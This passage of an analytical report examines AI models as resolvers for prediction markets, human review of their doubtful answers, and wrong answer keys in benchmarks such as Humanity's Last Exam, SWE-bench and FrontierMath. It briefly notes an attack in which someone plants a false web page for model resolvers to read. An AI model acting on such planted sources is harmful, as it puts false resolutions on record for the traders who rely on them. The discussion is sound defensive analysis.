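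The bot was about 78% accurate over more than 3,000 markets, and 95% accurate when "too early" and 50-50 resolutions were excluded. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution, which suggests that it often answered "too early" when a definite answer was already available. If so, its fault is the opposite of Gemini's and less harmful, since waiting too long delays a resolution while a false Yes puts a wrong answer on record. Accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where code could fetch the result. It was 72%, even without the "too early" cases, on markets about how often a speaker would say a certain word, because the bot had to find the right recording and an accurate transcript.

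One of the overseer's checks compares the answer with the market price. This can catch a gross error, but it also makes the resolver depend on the traders whose bets it is settling. If the price reflects how they expect UMA's voters to rule, as it did in the market on Trump and Xi, the bot may reconsider a correct answer because traders expect a different one. A safer design would send the question to a person when the answer and the price disagree.

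In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) of Chainlink had GPT-4o resolve 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It resolved 89.3% correctly overall, with 99.7% accuracy on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Each market had more than $100,000 in trading, so news coverage was probably better than for a typical question. The model had particular difficulty with questions involving time, such as how often Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in March or which of two announcements came first. Restating questions with explicit dates improved the results. Vass and colleagues also doubted that agreement among models would remove biases from similar training data.

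Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes an oracle that the company is building for more subjective questions. The oracle combines data providers, leading AI models and order-book data, meaning the offers to buy and sell in a market. Using order-book data raises the same concern as the price check in UMA's bot.

Others would let the model's answer stand unless people overturn it. a16z crypto, an investment firm, argues that traders could inspect such a resolver before they bet, and that a model has no stake in the outcome and can't take a bribe. But someone can still plant a false page for the model to read, and Kota points out that models that share a search would all read it.

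Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal from a company that develops AI systems for blockchains, adds a voting rule. The operator would fix the model and its prompt before the market opens, and token holders would need a large majority to overturn the answer. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to replace the answer. If it is wrong, a share just above 1 − α is enough to block the correction. Gensyn weighs these two dangers by how often each arises, which makes the system's vulnerability the larger of

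(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα.

This is lowest when α = 1 − ε. With a 5% error rate, overturning the model would take 95% of the votes.

Under this rule, however, a holder with slightly more than 5% of the votes could protect any false answer that suited their bets. UMA has had single holders with 10% and 25% of the votes. Fixing the model in advance also lets traders study how it resolves questions. If they know that it never annuls a question, or that it treats silence as No, they can look for markets where this will produce a false answer. Gensyn recognises that predictable errors make an attack cheaper, and recommends auditing the model on questions that have already resolved.

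### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can use disagreement among models to decide which questions need a person. When Kota's three models agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time, compared with 57.82% for the majority when they split. Confidence was informative only when they agreed:

| Vote | Average confidence | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.87% |
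| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

These counts allow a comparison of costs. In the FutureSearch study, resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At $60 an hour, that is $13 a question. Assume that people are wrong 2% of the time, and ignore the cost of the models, since Kota puts UMA's bot at about half a cent per question. The results for 1,189 questions are:

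| What people settle | Questions for people | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | 203 |
| Split votes | 211 | $2,743 | 118 |
| Split votes and low-confidence agreement | 626 | $8,138 | 25 |
| Everything | 1,189 | $15,457 | 24 |

Having people settle the split votes costs about $32 for each error prevented. Having them also settle the low-confidence agreements costs about $58 for each further error prevented. Having them settle the remaining 563 questions would cost another $7,319 and prevent only about one more error. A developer with this budget should therefore stop at 626 questions, unless a single wrong answer would be extremely expensive.

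People would probably get more than 2% of the doubtful questions wrong, since these are harder than average. If they got 10% wrong, the 626-question policy would leave about 75 wrong answers, but having people settle every question would leave almost as many. The accuracy of the confident group is less certain, because Kota split high from low confidence at the median of the same questions he used to measure accuracy, and many of those questions came from the same market. A developer should set the cutoff on one set of questions and check it on another, with separate results for each subject, because accuracy can differ widely between subjects. In Kota's data, voting was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies.

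Identifying difficult questions when they are written would be convenient, but the study of 259 disputed markets found that models could barely do this from the rules alone. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) had more success with 529,408 markets, of which 1,634 (0.31%) were disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, its method ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. Markets that relied on a published number had the fewest disputes. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword had a dispute rate of 1.64%, about five times the average.

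Even so, most warnings are false because disputes are rare. If the riskiest tenth of those markets included 40% of the disputes, which is plausible for a method of that quality, a developer would have to review about 52,900 markets to find 650 disputes, or one in 81. Such a ranking can help a question writer decide which rules to reread, but a developer should wait for the evidence before deciding which answers need human review.

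Models can agree and all be wrong, so people should also settle some questions on which the models agree. The most likely candidates are questions where the models answered No only because they found no report, or where no model could open the source named in the rules. Each model should also be able to answer "not enough evidence", as Kota recommends, and one such answer should send the question to a person. Reviewing a random 5% of the confident answers would add 28 questions and $364 in this example. A sample that small would usually contain at most one error, so the developer would have to combine several batches before trusting the measured error rate.

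## Correcting the answer keys of benchmarks

A model that resolves questions about the news has to find the answers, but for most benchmarks an expert or a programmer has already written an answer key, as a list of answers or a set of tests, and that key is the official source. Experts make mistakes, and the best models now rival them in many subjects, so the model being graded sometimes has good grounds to challenge the key.

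### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, together with the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describe how they collected them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, from which human reviewers and the organisers chose the final set. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions.

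This filter selects questions with wrong answer keys as well as difficult ones, because a question looks hard when a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer attached and the models matched none of them, all 2,100 would have gone forward and made up 16% of the 13,000 that did. Human reviewers then had to catch any wrong answers, but their instructions did not require them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

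In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published literature. FutureHouse estimated that 29% were wrong, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only about five atoms of oganesson, and theory predicts that it would be a solid.

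The exam's makers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object before an answer counts as faulty.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its review. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then revised the exam itself in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on such benchmarks, so their employer has an interest in the answer key.

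### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works, so the tests are the answer key. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing the faulty ones.

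Many faults survived in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. The tests for one task imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

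The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for one model. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and that is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some faults favoured the models, because weak tests accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

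### How FrontierMath's error rate grew

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. A second review of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20 by the time Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the set for the research organisation Epoch AI in *FrontierMath*.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch released a second version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, 147 were faulty. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12, leaving 338 problems in the benchmark.

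The most likely reason for such a large difference is that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. If the true rate had been 42% all along, they would have caught about one in eight. Some of the difference may also come from changes to the benchmark since 2024, or from the 42% including errors that were not fatal. Random sampling avoids bias in choosing which problems to review, but it doesn't help if reviewers lack the time or skill to find a mistake in a day-long calculation.

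### A model that was right before its examiners

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49 of them.

Astra initially scored lower because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. They rechecked those answers and consulted the specialists who had written the problems. The specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once they corrected them, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so even a few such errors would have noticeably lowered a nearly perfect model's score.

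There are good reasons to trust the corrections. The specialists gained nothing by admitting a mistake, and the answers are mostly long numbers that nobody could guess. However, the review started from Astra's apparent failures, so it could easily have missed an error that Astra shared with the key. Astra and a specialist would be unlikely to make the same error independently, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues also explain each of the four failures of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This offers some protection against shared errors, because a correct answer from Opus that contradicted a wrong key would have been marked as a failure.

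Two other problems did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues expanded the answer key to accept answers that followed the conventions the tested models had used. That was fair to those models, but a future model that uses another valid convention could still be marked wrong.

### Why wrong keys matter more as scores rise

If 4% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that is always right scores 96%. A model that scores 98% must have matched the wrong answer on at least half of the faulty questions. In general, let w be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Then

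score = (1 − w)a + wm.

The table shows what happens with w at 4% for a model that never matches a wrong key:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Share of failures that fall on wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 8% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 45% |
| 99% | 95.0% | 81% |

A developer who studies the strongest model's failures will mostly find errors in the answer key, whereas the weakest model's failures are mostly its own mistakes. Strong models also become harder to compare, since a model that matches half of the wrong answers in the key gains two points, and the true difference between the models may be smaller than that.

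A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the expert, by guessing, or by having seen the key during training. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-5.2 model passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to the model's score. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description did not spell out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes from memory.

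Models probably also gained a few points on SWE-Bench Pro by remembering an unstated requirement or happening to satisfy it. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a weak test, about 25% of the benchmark rejects sound work or misleads the model by the engineers' counts, and about 23% by the agents' counts. A model that simply followed the descriptions would then score at most 75% to 77%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%.

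### Reviewing only the failures

Most of the visible errors in a benchmark are in the questions that a strong model fails, so reviewers may be tempted to check only those. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for four of the six physics benchmarks they audited in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions and sent the 250 it failed to physicists in the relevant subfields. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 143 cases, the grading program in 95, and the model in only 12.

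Some of the errors are easy to confirm. A question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio cannot be negative, yet the key gave −√2. The correct answer is 2 − √2. On another benchmark, the key was right, but the grading program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

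These findings show that the old scores were too low. They do not give the error rate of whole benchmarks, because nobody reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol passed. Some of those questions may also have wrong keys that the model happened to match.

Wrong answer keys can distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the key is wrong on 40 of the questions. Both models are right on 30 of those 40. On the other 10, B is right and A gives the same wrong answer as the key. A therefore scores 880 and B scores 860, although they are equally accurate.

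| Key used for scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 86% |
| Corrected where A failed | 91% | 89% |
| Corrected throughout | 90% | 90% |

Reviewing only A's failures fixes the 30 errors that lowered A's score and leaves the 10 that raised it. A now scores higher than it should, and its false lead over B remains. The error rate among the reviewed keys is also 25% (30 of 120), although only 4% of all the keys are wrong.

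The audit of UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, may have favored GPT-5.6-Sol. Before the audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 86.5% to 83.0%. The physicists then removed 18 flawed questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and on the remaining 82 it led Gemini by 92.1% to 90.9%. Removing those questions was right, but any flawed questions that only Gemini had failed stayed in. The change of lead is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at physics, and the improved grading program accounts for some of the change.

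For the other two benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers. They found flaws in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, and in 21 of the 56 they examined in CritPt, which covers current research. These are actual error rates for the questions reviewed, and they are high enough to support the study's main conclusion without the biased part.

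On a larger benchmark, blind review of a random sample avoids the bias. The auditor draws questions from the whole set, including those that every model passes. A reviewer solves each question without seeing the key or any model's answer. If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, a second reviewer compares the two without knowing which is which. If 8 of 200 sampled keys are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The auditor can then use the sample to correct an average score, by the method described earlier for fast and official labels.

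However, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that sample would find only about a fifth of the wrong keys. To repair the key, maintainers still have to search where errors are likely. They can reduce the bias by reviewing the failures of several unrelated models and mixing in questions that all of them passed.

### Who rules on a correction

The procedures that benchmark makers use are much looser than those of the prediction markets:

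| Procedure | Deadline | Last judge | Cost of a frivolous claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue list | Usually none | Whoever maintains the benchmark | None |
| Public review period (Humanity's Last Exam) | End of the period | The organisers | None stated |
| Error bounty (FrontierMath) | None stated | Epoch AI | None stated |
| Versioned release (FrontierMath v2) | In effect, the release date | Epoch AI | None stated |
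| Outside adjudicators (Ansari and colleagues) | End of the study | Physicists in each subfield | Not applicable, as the auditors choose the cases |

None of them clearly combines a deadline, a named final judge and a penalty for frivolous claims. A penalty matters more now that a company can have a model write a plausible objection to every question it failed. Instead of the deposit suggested earlier for disputed labels, maintainers could limit each company to perhaps 20 claims per release and lower that limit in the next release for every claim they reject. They could also announce release dates in advance and accept claims until a month before each one.

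A judge with no stake in the scores can be hard to find. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' conflict-of-interest statement, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. OpenAI can therefore report errors that its rivals cannot see. There is no sign that this shaped the corrections, but a judge who receives a claim from one company should also check how other companies' models answered the question.

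Outsiders can't challenge a secret answer key. CritPt's official solutions are unpublished, so the auditors derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 challenges when graded against these solutions, before the auditors had repaired any questions. The firm Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on the full set of 70. Even if the model had failed the other 14 challenges, it would have scored 66% on the auditors' key, about twice the reported figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grading. Outsiders can't confirm this because the official system reports only a total score, not which answers it rejected.

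If the key is published, models may learn it in training. Humanity's Last Exam therefore keeps a separate private set of questions to test for memorisation, while anyone can dispute the public ones. Another option is to give a few outside experts confidential access to a secret key.

### Whether to freeze or correct the key

Freezing an answer key keeps scores comparable. If a model scored 60% last year and its successor scores 70% with the same questions, key and grading program, the improvement did not come from changed answers. Developers also retire old models, so those models can't be tested on rewritten questions. And if maintainers can change the key after seeing the results, companies will press for changes that raise their models' scores.

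FrontierMath gives this argument some support. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections but the rankings stayed broadly similar. An answer key with many errors can evidently still rank models in roughly the right order.

But many people use a score to judge what a model can do, and a ranking is not enough for that. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and deployment. On PRISM-Physics, another of the audited benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy went from 13.0% to 94.6% after Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions and replaced the grading program. Someone who relied on the first number would have thought the model could barely do advanced physics. A frozen key also becomes less useful for ranking as models approach its ceiling, where a higher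 score may only mean that a model has matched more of the key's errors.

Publishing both versions partly addresses each argument. Epoch still links to the first version of FrontierMath and has rescored some notable models. Suppose an old model scores 60% on version 1 and 75% on the corrected version 2, while a new model scores 66% and 84%. The new model is 9 points better on version 2. Comparing the old model's version 1 score with the new model's version 2 score would show a 24-point improvement, most of which comes from the corrected answer key.

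Rescoring takes little work when only the answer key has changed, because maintainers can compare the stored outputs with the new answers. If they have rewritten a question, the model has to answer it again. A retired model can no longer be run, so maintainers can rescore it only on questions whose wording is unchanged, and should use only those questions to compare it with newer models.

A version number is useful only if everyone reports it and it covers the questions and the grading program as well as the answer key. CritPt now exists in at least three forms: the official set, the 54 challenges that Ansari and colleagues kept, and a version for which Anthropic obtained corrections to 31 problem statements. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, and the earlier Fable 5 scored 78.2% on the 54 challenges. The ten-point difference does not measure how much the model improved,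 because the questions, the judge and the number of attempts all differed.
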